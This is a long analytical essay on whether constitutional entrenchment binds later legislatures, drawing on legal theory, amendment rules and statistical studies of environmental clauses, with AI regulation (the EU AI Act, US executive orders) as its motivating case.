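# Constitutional Entrenchment and Later Legislation on Emerging Technology Risks

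## What entrenchment is and how to tell whether it constrains a legislature

Constitutional entrenchment means making a legal rule harder to change than an ordinary statute, usually by placing it in a constitution. Countries have long protected elections, courts and basic liberties in this way. Since the 1970s, most have added clauses on the environment, and a few have added clauses on particular technologies, such as nuclear power and genetic engineering. Governments could in principle do the same for rules on artificial intelligence, many of which are in statutes and executive orders that a later government can undo. Whether they would gain anything depends largely on whether the older clauses have changed the laws that legislatures pass and the way courts decide cases.

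"Constitution" here means the fundamental law of a state, not the document of the same name on which some AI companies train their models.

### Why a statute cannot protect itself

A statute is a law that a legislature passes by its ordinary procedure, normally a simple majority vote. A constitution ranks above statutes and sets up the institutions that make them. Legislators can change it only by following its amendment rule, which may require a two-thirds vote, the agreement of two successive parliaments or a referendum. Some amendment rules are much harder to satisfy than others. According to Hickey (2025), in *Environmental Protection in Constitutions Assessment Tool*, a guide from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, the usual reason for putting a provision in a constitution is that a change of government cannot easily overturn it. But Hickey adds that statutes hold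 more detail, and that legislatures can change them quickly when new problems arise.

In many systems, a legislature cannot protect a statute from later legislatures by writing the protection into the statute itself. Young (2023), in *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty*, explains that the Westminster parliament can pass any law except one that binds a later parliament. Young imagines an act that gives women a right to equal pay, followed by an act under which male firefighters earn more than female ones. Even if the later act doesn't mention the earlier one, courts treat the contradiction as an implied repeal and apply the later act.

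American courts hold to much the same principle, that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors". Vermeule and Posner (2002) quote this formula in *Legislative Entrenchment* and then argue against it. *State Con Law Case of the Week*, published by the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, describes a South Carolina case that applied the principle. A statute had set a two-thirds requirement for later legislatures, and the state's supreme court struck it down because, unless the constitution provides otherwise, "the General Assembly shall legislate by majority vote".

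Britain gives some acts an intermediate level of protection. Its courts treat them as "constitutional statutes", which parliament keeps its full power to repeal but cannot repeal by implication. If the equal-pay act were one of these, parliament could still pay the male firefighters more, but it would have to do so expressly, for instance by stating that the new rule applied "notwithstanding" the old one. Young calls this kind of protection an "entrenchment effect".

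Most written constitutions also provide for constitutional review, which is a court's power to test a statute against the constitution and to annul it or send it back. In *Governing with Judges*, Stone Sweet (2000) contrasts two models. In the United States, any judge can hold a statute unconstitutional, but only when deciding a real dispute between parties. In the European model, only a special constitutional court can do this, and in some countries opposition politicians can refer a new law to it before the law has affected anyone. Whether a clause constrains a legislature therefore depends partly on standing, the legal conditions that a person or body must meet to bring a case. If nobody has standing to invoke a clause, it may never reach a judge.

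Two further doctrines affect how far a clause reaches. Constitutional rights traditionally restrain the state, yet pollution and most new technologies come from companies. Under the duty to protect, the state must also shield people's constitutional rights from harm by private parties, by legislating if necessary. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used similar reasoning in 1975 to annul a law decriminalising abortion, holding that the fetus had a constitutional right to life. The second doctrine, preemption, allows federal law in the United States to override state law, including state constitutions. The EU similarly claims supremacy for its law over the law of its member states, including their constitutions. A clause that tightly binds one legislature can therefore still be overridden by the laws of another.

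### Four kinds of clause

Several of the examples here come from Switzerland because its *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation* covers an unusual range of subjects.

A rights clause gives people an entitlement that they may be able to claim in court. Under Article 13 of the Swiss *Federal Constitution*, everyone can claim protection "against the misuse of their personal data". A state-duty clause directs the state to pursue an aim without giving individuals a right to it. The standard example is Article 20a of Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*. The English text on the website of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reads in part: "the state shall protect the natural foundations of life and animals by legislation".

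A technology clause bans, restricts or regulates a named technology. Article 120 of the *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation* opens with a general aim, "Human beings and their environment shall be protected against the misuse of gene technology", and leaves the details to federal legislation. Article 119 itself outlaws every kind of human cloning and forbids anyone to alter the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos.

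A numeric clause fixes a quantity. Article 75b of the Swiss constitution, for example, allows "no more than 20 per cent" of the homes in any commune to be second homes, which anyone with a housing register can check. But competent lawyers could disagree about whether a given use of gene technology counts as "misuse".

### What it means to constrain

A clause constrains a legislature if the legislature passes a different law than it would have passed without the clause. This definition is hard to apply because no one can observe the law that would have passed otherwise.

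France came close to showing both in 1982. A new Socialist government wanted to nationalise the country's five largest industrial groups, 36 banks and two investment companies. The Senate rejected the bill three times as a violation of the right to property, but the government's majority in the National Assembly overrode it. The opposition then referred the bill to the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation. In January 1982 the Council held that parliament could nationalise companies but annulled the bill, chiefly because the compensation for shareholders fell short of what the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 requires. It also set out how the government should have calculated the payments. The government copied that formula into a second bill, and the cost of nationalisation rose by 25 per cent, as Stone Sweet reports. The same government and majority passed both bills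 within months of each other, so it is hard to attribute the increase to anything but the constitution and the court. If anything, the figure understates their effect, because the government's own legal adviser, the Council of State, had already pressed successfully for more generous compensation before the first bill reached parliament.

Cases this clear are rare. An observer usually has to rely on indirect signs, and it helps to distinguish four: laws passed, bills dropped or redrafted, laws struck down, and real-world outcomes.

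Later laws are the easiest sign of constraint to find. If a country adopts an environmental clause and its parliament passes an environmental statute citing it a few years later, the parliament might still have passed the same statute without the clause, and a citation is easy to add. The evidence is stronger when the drafting history shows that legislators included a particular provision because the constitution required it.

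Of the signs of constraint, dropped or redrafted bills fit the definition most closely. Political scientists call this autolimitation, which Engst defines in the words of Georg Vanberg: "the legislature censors its own behavior preemptively in anticipation of judicial review". It is also the hardest sign to observe, since much of it happens inside ministries before a bill exists. One case that did become visible followed the Spanish constitutional court's annulment of an abortion reform in 1985. The Socialist majority seriously considered adding an exception for social hardship to the corrected bill but left it out, probably to avoid more controversy and a second round of review, according to Stone Sweet. Because no court ruled on that exception, counting judgments would miss this case.

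Laws struck down are public and easy to count, but the counts should not be used to rank legislatures by how constrained they are. In Stone Sweet's figures from the 1980s and 1990s, the French opposition referred about a third of all new laws to the Council after 1981, and 54 per cent of referrals ended in at least partial annulment, while the German court had annulled 4.6 per cent of federal laws by 1991. A low count may mean that legislators draft carefully or that judges are holding back.

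Schroeder (2022), in *Pushing Boundaries*, uses a simple game between a lawmaker and a court to work out when each happens. Suppose that a lawmaker who would obey an adverse ruling values a law at *b* and would lose *c* if defeated in court. This lawmaker starts to hold back once the probability that the law is unconstitutional reaches *b*/(*b* + *c*). That threshold is always below 50 per cent, because a lawmaker who valued the law at more than *c* would defy the court. If the law is worth half of *c*, the threshold is one in three, and at any lower risk even an obedient lawmaker will go ahead. The court, in turn, has to allow for lawmakers who would defy it. Let *a* be the harm that the court sees in leaving an unconstitutional law in place, and *k* the damage to its authority if the lawmaker ignores the ruling. Once the probability of facing a defiant lawmaker exceeds *a*/(*a* + *k*),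 the court upholds every law, including those it considers unconstitutional.

German practice fits the model in part. Former members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, told Schroeder that they used past rulings and expert testimony to judge the risk of a veto, but lawmakers did not always give way to that risk. In December 2008 the Bundestag let police covertly monitor suspects' online activities, although the court had struck down nearly identical provisions in a state law months earlier and constitutional lawyers had warned that it would strike down the federal law too. Across reviewed federal laws adopted between 1977 and 2015, the court struck down fewer of those passed despite credible advice that they were unconstitutional than of the others. This evidence is observational and comes from one country with an unusually strong court. Still, it means that when a court strikes down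 few laws, the constraint on the legislature can as easily be weak as strong.

Most people ultimately care about outcomes, such as cleaner air or a smaller public debt, but these are also the least directly tied to the clause. Air can get cleaner because factories close, and it can stay just as dirty under a strict statute that no inspector enforces.

### Silent clauses and willing countries

Some clauses never produce a court case, either because they deter conflicting bills or because they have no effect. A flat ban on human cloning might be so clear that no minister would waste time on a bill to permit it. Another clause might be ineffective because nobody has standing to sue, the judges are not independent, or officials ignore it. *Environmental Constitutionalism* (2017), a comparative study of why countries adopt environmental clauses, cites research on Saudi Arabia to show how little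 such a provision can change under an autocracy. Since neither kind of clause leaves a litigation record, telling them apart requires other evidence, such as legal advice to ministers, committee testimony and abandoned drafts.

Comparing countries that have a clause with countries that don't introduces selection bias, because countries did not adopt these clauses at random. By the count in *Environmental Constitutionalism*, 148 of the world's 196 national constitutions had some environmental provision in 2017. Amendments succeeded where the public and politicians backed them and where campaigners could tie the environment to national values. Such countries would probably have passed stricter environmental laws even without a clause, so the comparison can overstate the clause's effect. It can also understate the effect, because environmental damage at home is one of the pressures behind adoption.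 A country that amends its constitution because its rivers are polluted will still have poor environmental data for years afterwards.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing countries that were about equally likely to protect a given right in their constitutions. Chilton and Versteeg did this for six political rights in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, using the record of constitutional rights adopted since 1946 to estimate how inclined each country was to adopt such rights in each year. This comparison is fairer, but only as good as the estimate.

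### AI rules without entrenchment

Two kinds of AI rule are the most likely candidates for entrenchment. The first is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used to train a model above which legal duties apply. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP and presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission must amend the figure when technical progress makes it out of date.

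An evaluation duty is a legal duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and to document or report the results. The AI Act also imposes one in Article 55, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Providers of these models must evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Article 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025.

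The United States briefly had a version of both. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The reports had to include the results of any red-team (adversarial) tests on matters such as biological weapons and self-replication, but the order did not require companies to run these tests.

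Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months before President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th of 78 items. Trump's stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, not AI. An executive order is admittedly the easiest kind of rule to remove, since a president can revoke a predecessor's order alone, whereas repealing a statute takes a new act of Congress.

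Trump's own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, did not restore the duties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, but they are free to decline. Officials are to use a classified test of hacking ability, rather than training compute, to decide which models qualify.

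## Why a constitution would bind later legislatures, and how tightly it can

Placing duties like those of Order 14110 in a constitution would constrain even later voters who had good reasons to remove them, so whoever proposes it owes those voters a justification. One common justification is that a community, like a person, can be wise to limit its own future choices. The other is that many people whom today's laws will affect cannot vote because they do not exist yet.

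### Ulysses and his crew

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song without swimming to his death, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ordered them to ignore him if he begged for release. Philosophers call this precommitment. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes a seventeenth-century passage in which Spinoza likens Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks established law.

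People may expect to choose badly later because passion will sway them, but the political theorist Jon Elster, in an essay translated into Spanish as *Ulises revisitado*, adds that they also abandon plans when calm, because of how they weigh the future. Economists usually assume that a benefit *t* years away keeps a share *r*^*t* of its value, where *r* is a constant below one. Behavioural psychologists prefer 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* measures impatience. Let *k* be 1, and suppose that a parliament can have a benefit of 10 in year 10 or a benefit of 15 in year 12. Today the first is worth 10/11, or 0.91, and the second 15/13, or 1.15, so the parliament plans to wait. But in year 10 the early benefit is worth 10 and the later one only 15/3, or 5, so the parliament takes the early one. This reversal cannot happen under the economists' formula. Elster thinks it at least conceivable that the US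 Congress treats balancing the budget this way, as an excellent idea for some later year. A constitutional limit such as Germany's debt brake would hold a legislature to its plan.

Sometimes a government needs to bind itself because others expect it to break its promises. A government that promises zero inflation can gain by breaking its word once unions have settled for low wages, since a little inflation then makes workers cheaper to hire. The unions foresee this and demand higher wages from the start, so the country ends up with inflation and no extra jobs, even though the government meant no harm. A binding promise would help, but Elster doubts that anyone could write a good one into a constitution. A simple rule, such as a fixed money supply, would prevent the government from responding to unexpected events, and a rule that covered every contingency would be impossibly complex. Many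 countries have instead given the decision to an independent central bank.

Elster had once used central banks and regular elections as examples of societies binding themselves. In the later essay he admits he took the idea too seriously, and partly accepts a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. In 1791 the French assembly barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature, and the king had no part in that decision. A majority can also bind its opponents. If 51 per cent of a constitutional assembly favours strong property rights but expects to lose support, it can write a clause that takes 67 per cent to remove. Elster does find some real cases of self-binding, such as the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90, which created a court with the power to strike down parliament's own laws.

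Ropes held Ulysses to the mast, but a society has nothing outside itself to hold it, apart from a few international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks why politicians who would otherwise abandon a commitment would not also abandon the court or procedure that protects it. The 1982 French nationalisation shows that governments sometimes do obey such constraints, but the Ulysses metaphor does not explain why.

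Holmes (1988) makes a sturdier argument in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*. As Kis (2009) summarises it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, a crowd of individuals cannot decide anything together until it has settled how to decide. If the procedure were open to challenge every time, later generations could not govern themselves, so fixing it gives them a power they would otherwise lack. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that this is only "procedural pre-decision", because it leaves a community free to reach any result it likes. Waldron seems right about that. Holmes's argument supports entrenching elections, voting rules and the amendment rule itself, but it gives much less support to a clause on forests or nuclear power, which rules out particular results.

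### People who cannot vote yet

Clauses of that second kind are more often justified by the interests of future people. Elected governments have a short-term bias, which *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues) attributes to the length of electoral cycles, political incentives and the difficulty of knowing what future people will want. If a government pays for basic research or a low-carbon power grid now, its successor can take the credit or cancel the work.

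González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, sorts the remedies into two groups. Insulating devices move a decision to an independent body, such as a central bank. Constraining devices leave it with elected politicians but make it harder for them to depart from rules that are fair to later generations. A constitutional clause is a constraining device. Its durability is part of its appeal, because companies and ministries will be more willing to make sacrifices for a distant goal if they expect the next government to keep pursuing it.

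*A Novel German Precedent for Protecting Future Generations* (Koessler and Araújo, 2021) makes the democratic case for involving judges. Future generations cannot vote, so a court that enforces the constitution can act as a counterweight to those who do. The argument is meant to cover climate change, as well as biological risks and unaligned AI.

Many constitutions now contain wording that a court could use to bind later legislatures. *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (2022) counts explicit references to future generations in 81 of 196 constitutions as of 2021. JESC (2025), a Jesuit policy centre, finds such commitments in 15 of the 27 EU member states. Before 1990, most references were in preambles, beside words such as "liberty" and "posterity". Later drafters attached them to the environment, natural resources and public finance, usually as state duties.

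Few of these clauses, if any, give unborn people rights that a court will enforce. As of 2022, Araújo and Koessler knew of no court that had enforced such rights, although judges had considered future people's interests in cases brought by living people. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that people often read too much into the clauses. *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* supports the modest reading, since a state duty can protect future conditions without giving rights to people who do not exist. Such a duty avoids that philosophical problem, but its enforcement depends on a living person or institution with standing.

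### The dead hand, mistakes and judges

A clause written for future people also restricts them, because they will find it as hard to amend as the generation that adopted it did. Thomas Jefferson thought this illegitimate. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he argued that the earth belongs to the living, calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any given time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution should lapse after that time. Madison answered that the living also inherit improvements from the dead, and that a government with an expiry date would be unstable. Fourteen American states have a milder version of Jefferson's idea, in which voters decide at fixed intervals whether to call a constitutional convention. This gives each generation a chance to revise the text, which stays in force if they do nothing. Automatic expiry would be a poor fit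 for clauses about the distant future, because they are useful only if people expect them to last.

Even a generation that accepts the constitution it inherits may find errors in it. At the Philadelphia convention in 1787, George Mason declared a mortal hatred of paper money but opposed a ban on it, because he could not foresee every emergency. He pointed out that the war just ended could not have been fought under such a ban. Italy's parliament heard a similar objection in 1946, when it decided against putting currency stability in the constitution. One reply is to entrench only what people will always need, such as clean water. Another is to write a broad principle and let each generation apply it to its own circumstances.

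The broader the principle, though, the more judges decide. Waldron, as Kis explains, objects to this shift of power. Ulysses knew better before the Sirens enchanted him than he did under their spell, but when a later parliament disagrees with a constitution's framers, nobody has shown that the framers were thinking more clearly. They may simply have held a different view in good faith. Ulysses's crew also had exact instructions, while judges must interpret phrases on which reasonable people differ. If the danger is a passing panic, Waldron adds, a compulsory delay would deal with it and leave the final decision to the majority.

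Kis answers that these objections would also count against representative government, which Waldron accepts, since members of parliament are a tiny minority of citizens and follow their own judgement instead of exact instructions. In Kis's view, people have good reason to bind themselves to any procedure that is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions, even if nobody involved is irrational. This defends the idea of precommitment, but it makes the case for entrenching a given clause depend on whether judges would in fact handle its subject better than legislators. The answer could differ between, say, free speech and reactor safety.

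The countries most in need of a clause may be the least likely to adopt it, because people may guard against a sudden passion but are unlikely to guard against one they expect to keep. Elster gives the example of Bulgaria, whose constitution-makers shared the public's hostility to the Turkish minority. Their 1991 constitution had the weakest minority protection of any new constitution in eastern Europe, and they included even that largely because of pressure from the Council of Europe.

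### What makes an amendment rule strict

Drafters can make a constitution harder to amend in several ways, including delays and supermajority requirements. A delay gives tempers time to cool. In Norway, for instance, one parliament can propose an amendment, but only the next can adopt it. A delay will not stop a majority that wants the same change for years. A supermajority requirement can, because it demands more votes than a simple majority and so lets a large enough minority block the amendment.

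Supermajority requirements can also prevent voting cycles. Suppose three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so simple majorities could keep changing the law forever without any voter changing their mind. Elster cites a proof by Caplin and Nalebuff that, under fairly weak assumptions about how voters' preferences vary, a 64 per cent requirement rules out such cycles. The drawback is that sometimes no proposal can win. That would be disastrous for an annual budget but matters less for a constitution, since the existing text stays in force.

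Many countries combine obstacles to amendment or let politicians trade one for another. In Bulgaria, an amendment needs three-quarters of all members of parliament in three votes on three different days. If it gets less than that but more than two-thirds, its supporters can bring it back after two to five months, and two-thirds is then enough. French politicians can choose between a three-fifths vote of parliament and a simple majority followed by a referendum. Federations often add the consent of their states or provinces.

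Some rules forbid amendment altogether. Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law bars any majority from amending the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. It does not cover the environmental duty in Article 20a. Elster notes that Article 79(3) does not list itself among the protected provisions, so a parliament might first repeal it by the normal procedure and then amend whatever it had protected. The constitutional court would probably object, so the clause's strength depends on the court as much as on the text.

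Politicians can also get around an amendment rule, or satisfy it. In 1962 Charles de Gaulle introduced direct presidential elections by referendum, skipping the required vote in parliament and relying on an article that most lawyers thought did not apply. Voters approved the change, and it stood. Elster describes how parliaments in India and Austria regularly responded to adverse court rulings by amending the constitution. Both countries had an amendment rule and a court willing to annul laws, but neither was much of an obstacle to a government with enough seats to amend the constitution.

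### Whether the rule predicts change

Scholars have tried to rank constitutions by how hard they are to amend. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* reports one ranking in which Argentina, Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States tie for first place. Yet these countries have amended their constitutions at very different rates. Germany has amended its Basic Law more than 60 times since 1949, the United States has adopted 27 amendments since 1789, and Japan made none in the first 75 years of its 1947 constitution.

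Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, compared the formal amendment rule with what they call amendment culture, a country's shared attitude to changing its constitution. Culture better predicted how often constitutions change. But they had no direct evidence of attitudes, so they used the amendment rate under the country's previous constitution instead. This is a weak stand-in, because countries often keep the same amendment rule when they replace a constitution, and the old rate may then reflect the rule rather than the culture. For example, Congress proposed amendments to the Articles of Confederation, the first US constitution, but every state had to agree, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone was enough to block a federal import tax. The Articles were never amended, which on this measure indicates a culture averse to amendment. The finding is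 still a good reason not to judge a clause's durability by the amendment rule alone, since how hard it is to meet a two-thirds requirement depends on whether the main parties agree.

A clause also disappears if the whole constitution does. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) gives an average lifespan of 19 years for all national constitutions and 43 for those of democracies. The constitutional scholar Richard Albert repeats these figures in an interview with Leviton in *Made to Be Broken*. The first happens to match Jefferson's. If the risk of replacement were the same every year, a constitution with an expected life of 19 years would have about a 7 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, and one with an expected life of 43 years about a 31 per cent chance. Making the text more rigid does not solve the problem, because people who cannot amend a constitution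 may replace or ignore it. For example, the unamendable constitution that John Locke helped to write for Carolina in 1669 did not last.

### Detailed constitutions that change often

*Constitutions Unentrenched* (Versteeg and Zackin, 2016) challenges the assumption made so far that constitutions are meant to be permanent, arguing that in most democracies they are not. It examines the constitutions of democratic countries and of American states, and finds that most are revised frequently. In each period when a region moved away from rigid texts, it finds, drafters were trying to limit the discretion of the officials and judges who would apply the constitution. They did this by writing very specific provisions and updating them as circumstances changed.

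Voters who distrust their legislature can write specific limits on taxes or debt into the constitution, instead of requiring "sound finances", a phrase that politicians and judges could stretch. If a limit turns out to be wrong, or a court reads the text in a way voters dislike, they can amend it. In *Tiered Constitutional Design*, Dixon and Landau contrast this long, detailed and flexible type of constitution, common among American states, with the short, abstract and rigid federal one.

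In this model, frequent amendment is how the constitution is supposed to work, whereas Elster saw it in India and Austria as a way around the constitution. Specific wording restrains a governing majority very little if that majority can change the text alone in parliament, but the same wording can bind the legislature tightly, without binding the public for long, if amendments need the voters' consent. Versteeg and Zackin's evidence concerns what drafters were trying to do, so it does not settle how well they succeeded. The model also does little for people not yet born, since it gives present voters more control.

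A constitution can protect different provisions with different rules. Most Canadian amendments require the consent of the federal parliament and of two-thirds of the provinces, which together must have at least half the population, but a change to the amendment procedure requires the consent of every province. Palau's nuclear clause has its own threshold of three-quarters of the votes in a referendum.

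### Binding a legislature without a constitution

Constitutional amendments take political capital that supporters of a policy often lack. A contributor to Verfassungsblog's debate on longtermism and the law therefore suggests climate acts as a substitute. These are ordinary statutes with targets as distant as 2050. A legislature might try to strengthen such an act by requiring a supermajority to repeal it, but a later simple majority may be able to repeal that requirement. In Poland after communism, the constitution let parliament overrule the constitutional court but did not specify the majority needed, so a statute required two-thirds. Elster considers this requirement essentially fictitious because parliament could change the statute by a simple majority.

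An entrenched statute would bind a later legislature only if courts enforced it, which American courts refuse to do. Vermeule and Posner argue that legislatures already bind their successors when they sign treaties, set up agencies or borrow money, and that an entrenched statute is no worse. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport object that a statute a later majority could not repeal would work exactly like a constitutional amendment. The US Constitution allows amendments only through Article V, which requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a legislature cannot achieve the same thing by an ordinary vote. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes their example of a Senate rule against tax increases. The objection seems sound for formal rules, since a treaty or a debt makes it harder for a later legislature to change course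 but leaves it the power to do so.

Making a policy difficult to repeal may be enough to preserve it in practice. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish formal entrenchment from functional entrenchment, by which politicians make a policy last without any special rule for repealing it. Politicians can redraw electoral districts, restrict who may vote, or pass decisions to courts, agencies and international bodies. Levinson and Sachs question whether the law has good grounds for policing formal entrenchment so much more strictly than functional entrenchment.

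Voters can also bind a legislature by passing a statute themselves. In California, the legislature may amend or repeal a voter-passed statute only with the voters' approval, unless the statute allows otherwise. Many of these statutes allow amendments on certain conditions. Proposition 103, a 1988 measure on insurance rates, lets the legislature amend it by a two-thirds vote if the amendment furthers its purposes. The legislature later exempted surety insurance, which guarantees that contractors and others meet their obligations. In 1995 the state's supreme court struck down the exemption because it did not further those purposes. The statute constrained the legislature much as a constitutional clause would, but only because the state constitution protects voter-passed laws.

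This route is also open to well-funded interests. Uber, Lyft and other companies paid for the campaign behind Proposition 22, which voters passed in 2020 to let app-based drivers remain independent contractors. The legislature needs a seven-eighths vote in each house to amend it, more than the two-thirds Congress needs to propose an amendment to the US Constitution. A simple majority of California's voters could still repeal it at the next election.

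## What the statistics show about environmental and other rights clauses

### From clause to statute

A clause that is hard to amend can stay in a constitution for decades without anyone acting on it. For *The Environmental Rights Revolution* (2012), the Canadian environmental lawyer David Boyd examined all 92 countries whose constitutions then gave people a right to live in a healthy environment, and found that 78 had written the right into major legislation. Jeffords and Minkler (2014) summarise the book's other findings in *Do Constitutions Matter?*. The right had a smaller but growing effect on lawsuits. It brought the most change in western Europe and in Latin American countries such as Argentina, where it shapes all of environmental law. Much of Africa lacked legal institutions strong enough to put it into effect.

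Boyd's figure of 78 out of 92 countries, or 85 per cent, has no comparison group because his count covers only countries that have the right. Many governments began passing modern environmental laws around 1970, whether or not their constitutions had an environmental clause. The US Congress passed the Clean Air Act that year under a constitution that does not mention the environment. For example, if 70 per cent of countries without the right passed similar laws over the same period, the right could explain about 15 of the 85 percentage points, and only if the two groups were otherwise alike.

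The count shows something about how laws are worded. In most of these countries, legislators or their drafters thought the right worth repeating, which gives campaigners and judges a second text to rely on. In 14 countries, the laws did not repeat the right. But repeating a right is easy for a legislature, and the count does not show how many of the 78 laws became stricter.

The American states of Hawaii, Illinois, Massachusetts, Montana and Pennsylvania adopted constitutional environmental rights or similar provisions in the 1970s, and New York followed in 2021. Yet statutes and regulations still provide the great majority of environmental protection at state level, according to *The Value of Constitutional Environmental Rights and Public Trusts* (2024), by the law professor John Dernbach, who has long argued that courts should take such clauses seriously.

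### Comparing environmental outcomes

Boyd also looked at the environment itself, using ecological footprints. A country's footprint is the area of land and water needed to supply its crops, livestock, fish, wood and energy and to absorb the carbon dioxide from its fossil fuels. In 2008, the 116 countries with an environmental clause had a smaller average footprint than the 34 without one. (The first group is larger than 92 presumably because it includes weaker provisions.) The difference was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

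Income is a bigger worry than chance, because richer people drive, fly, heat and eat more, which makes their footprints larger. Jeffords and Minkler list Australia, Canada, Denmark, Luxembourg and the United States among the countries that had no clause by 1999, while Chad, Malawi, Mali and Niger all had one. People in poor countries like these four would tend to have small footprints with or without a clause. Boyd ran similar comparisons among 30 members of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich. This reduces the problem but leaves few countries to compare.

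Boyd made a stronger claim in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca. He cited OECD reviews that attribute stronger environmental laws and better enforcement to constitutional protection. He also said that the link between constitutional protection and emissions of nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide was "not just a correlation" because it was statistically significant, but statistical significance does not establish causation. The OECD reviews are better evidence of cause, since the reviewers study one country at a time and can ask officials why a law changed.

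Jeffords and Minkler tried to do better with a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of the clause. They started from a coding of 198 constitutions as of 2010, of which 125 had at least one environmental provision. Each constitution got a point for each of seven features:

- a strongly worded duty on the state
- a weakly worded duty on the state
- a right to environmental information
- a right to a clean or healthy environment
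- a reference to future generations or sustainable development
- a duty on citizens
- a right to water

The sample therefore mixes rights clauses with state-duty clauses, and the score measures the wording of these clauses rather than their legal force. Germany and Uzbekistan both get two points. About 20 of the 125 constitutions also contain a statement that such provisions are only guidance for policy, which the score does not reflect.

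Jeffords and Minkler measured outcomes with the 2012 Environmental Performance Index, produced at Yale and Columbia universities, which rates countries from 0 to 100. Seventy per cent of the rating concerns ecosystems, including forest loss, fish stocks and carbon emissions per person. The rest concerns environmental health, such as child mortality, indoor air pollution and access to clean water. Because the index draws on data from 2000 to 2010, they left out countries that adopted a clause in those years. Missing data ruled out others, leaving 71 countries in the main comparison.

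An ordinary regression compares countries with and without a clause while holding other measured differences constant, here income, the rule of law, population density, continent and membership of a UN treaty on social rights. It cannot adjust for unmeasured differences, such as how much voters care about nature, so it does not remove selection bias.

An instrumental variable is meant to get around this. It is something that makes a country more likely to adopt a clause but can affect the environment in no other way. A lottery that assigned clauses to countries would be ideal. Without one, Jeffords and Minkler used three substitutes:

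- the number of constitutions that already had an environmental provision when a country wrote its own, since drafters copy from abroad
- the number of other social and economic rights in the constitution, out of eight, such as rights to primary education and old-age benefits
- the age of the constitution or of the environmental provision, whichever was younger

The method first uses the instruments to predict which countries have a clause, then compares environmental scores with those predictions instead of with the actual clauses. If the instruments are sound, the predictions are not influenced by green-minded voters.

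The estimates below give the difference in points that Jeffords and Minkler associate with having a clause, after all the adjustments just listed.

| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Ordinary regression | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 1.4 | 6.0 (significant) |
| Ecosystems | 2.9 | 8.9 (significant) |
| Environmental health | −1.5 | 0.7 |

Six points is a large effect. Countries in the sample scored from 32 to 70 on the whole index, and six points is about three-fifths of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about half a point to nearly 12. In the instrumented analysis of the seven-feature score, each extra feature added about 2.3 points.

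### Whether the instruments are credible

The result depends almost entirely on the instruments, since the ordinary regression found no significant difference. Using the instruments made the estimated effect more than four times as large. That is odd, because if green-minded countries are the ones that adopt clauses, the ordinary regression should exaggerate the effect and the instruments should shrink it. The instruments may still be sound, because pollution at home also drives adoption, which could hide a real benefit in the ordinary regression, and errors in coding the clauses would pull that estimate towards zero. But faulty instruments could also produce the larger estimate.

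Jeffords and Minkler themselves doubt their third instrument, the constitution's age. A young constitution often belongs to a young country, which has had less time to develop environmental policy, so age could affect the environment directly. They concede that this would make the instrument invalid. They also tried using age as an ordinary control, which would have addressed the objection, but kept it as an instrument after finding that the change weakened their results. Researchers usually choose instruments because the argument for them is strong, and a result that weakens when a doubtful instrument is removed deserves less confidence.

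Counting other social rights has a similar weakness. The count is useful only if the politics that put pensions and schooling into a constitution have no separate effect on forests or fisheries. But a party that wants the state to guarantee pensions may well want it to regulate factories too. Long lists of rights also tend to come from certain periods, regions and styles of government.

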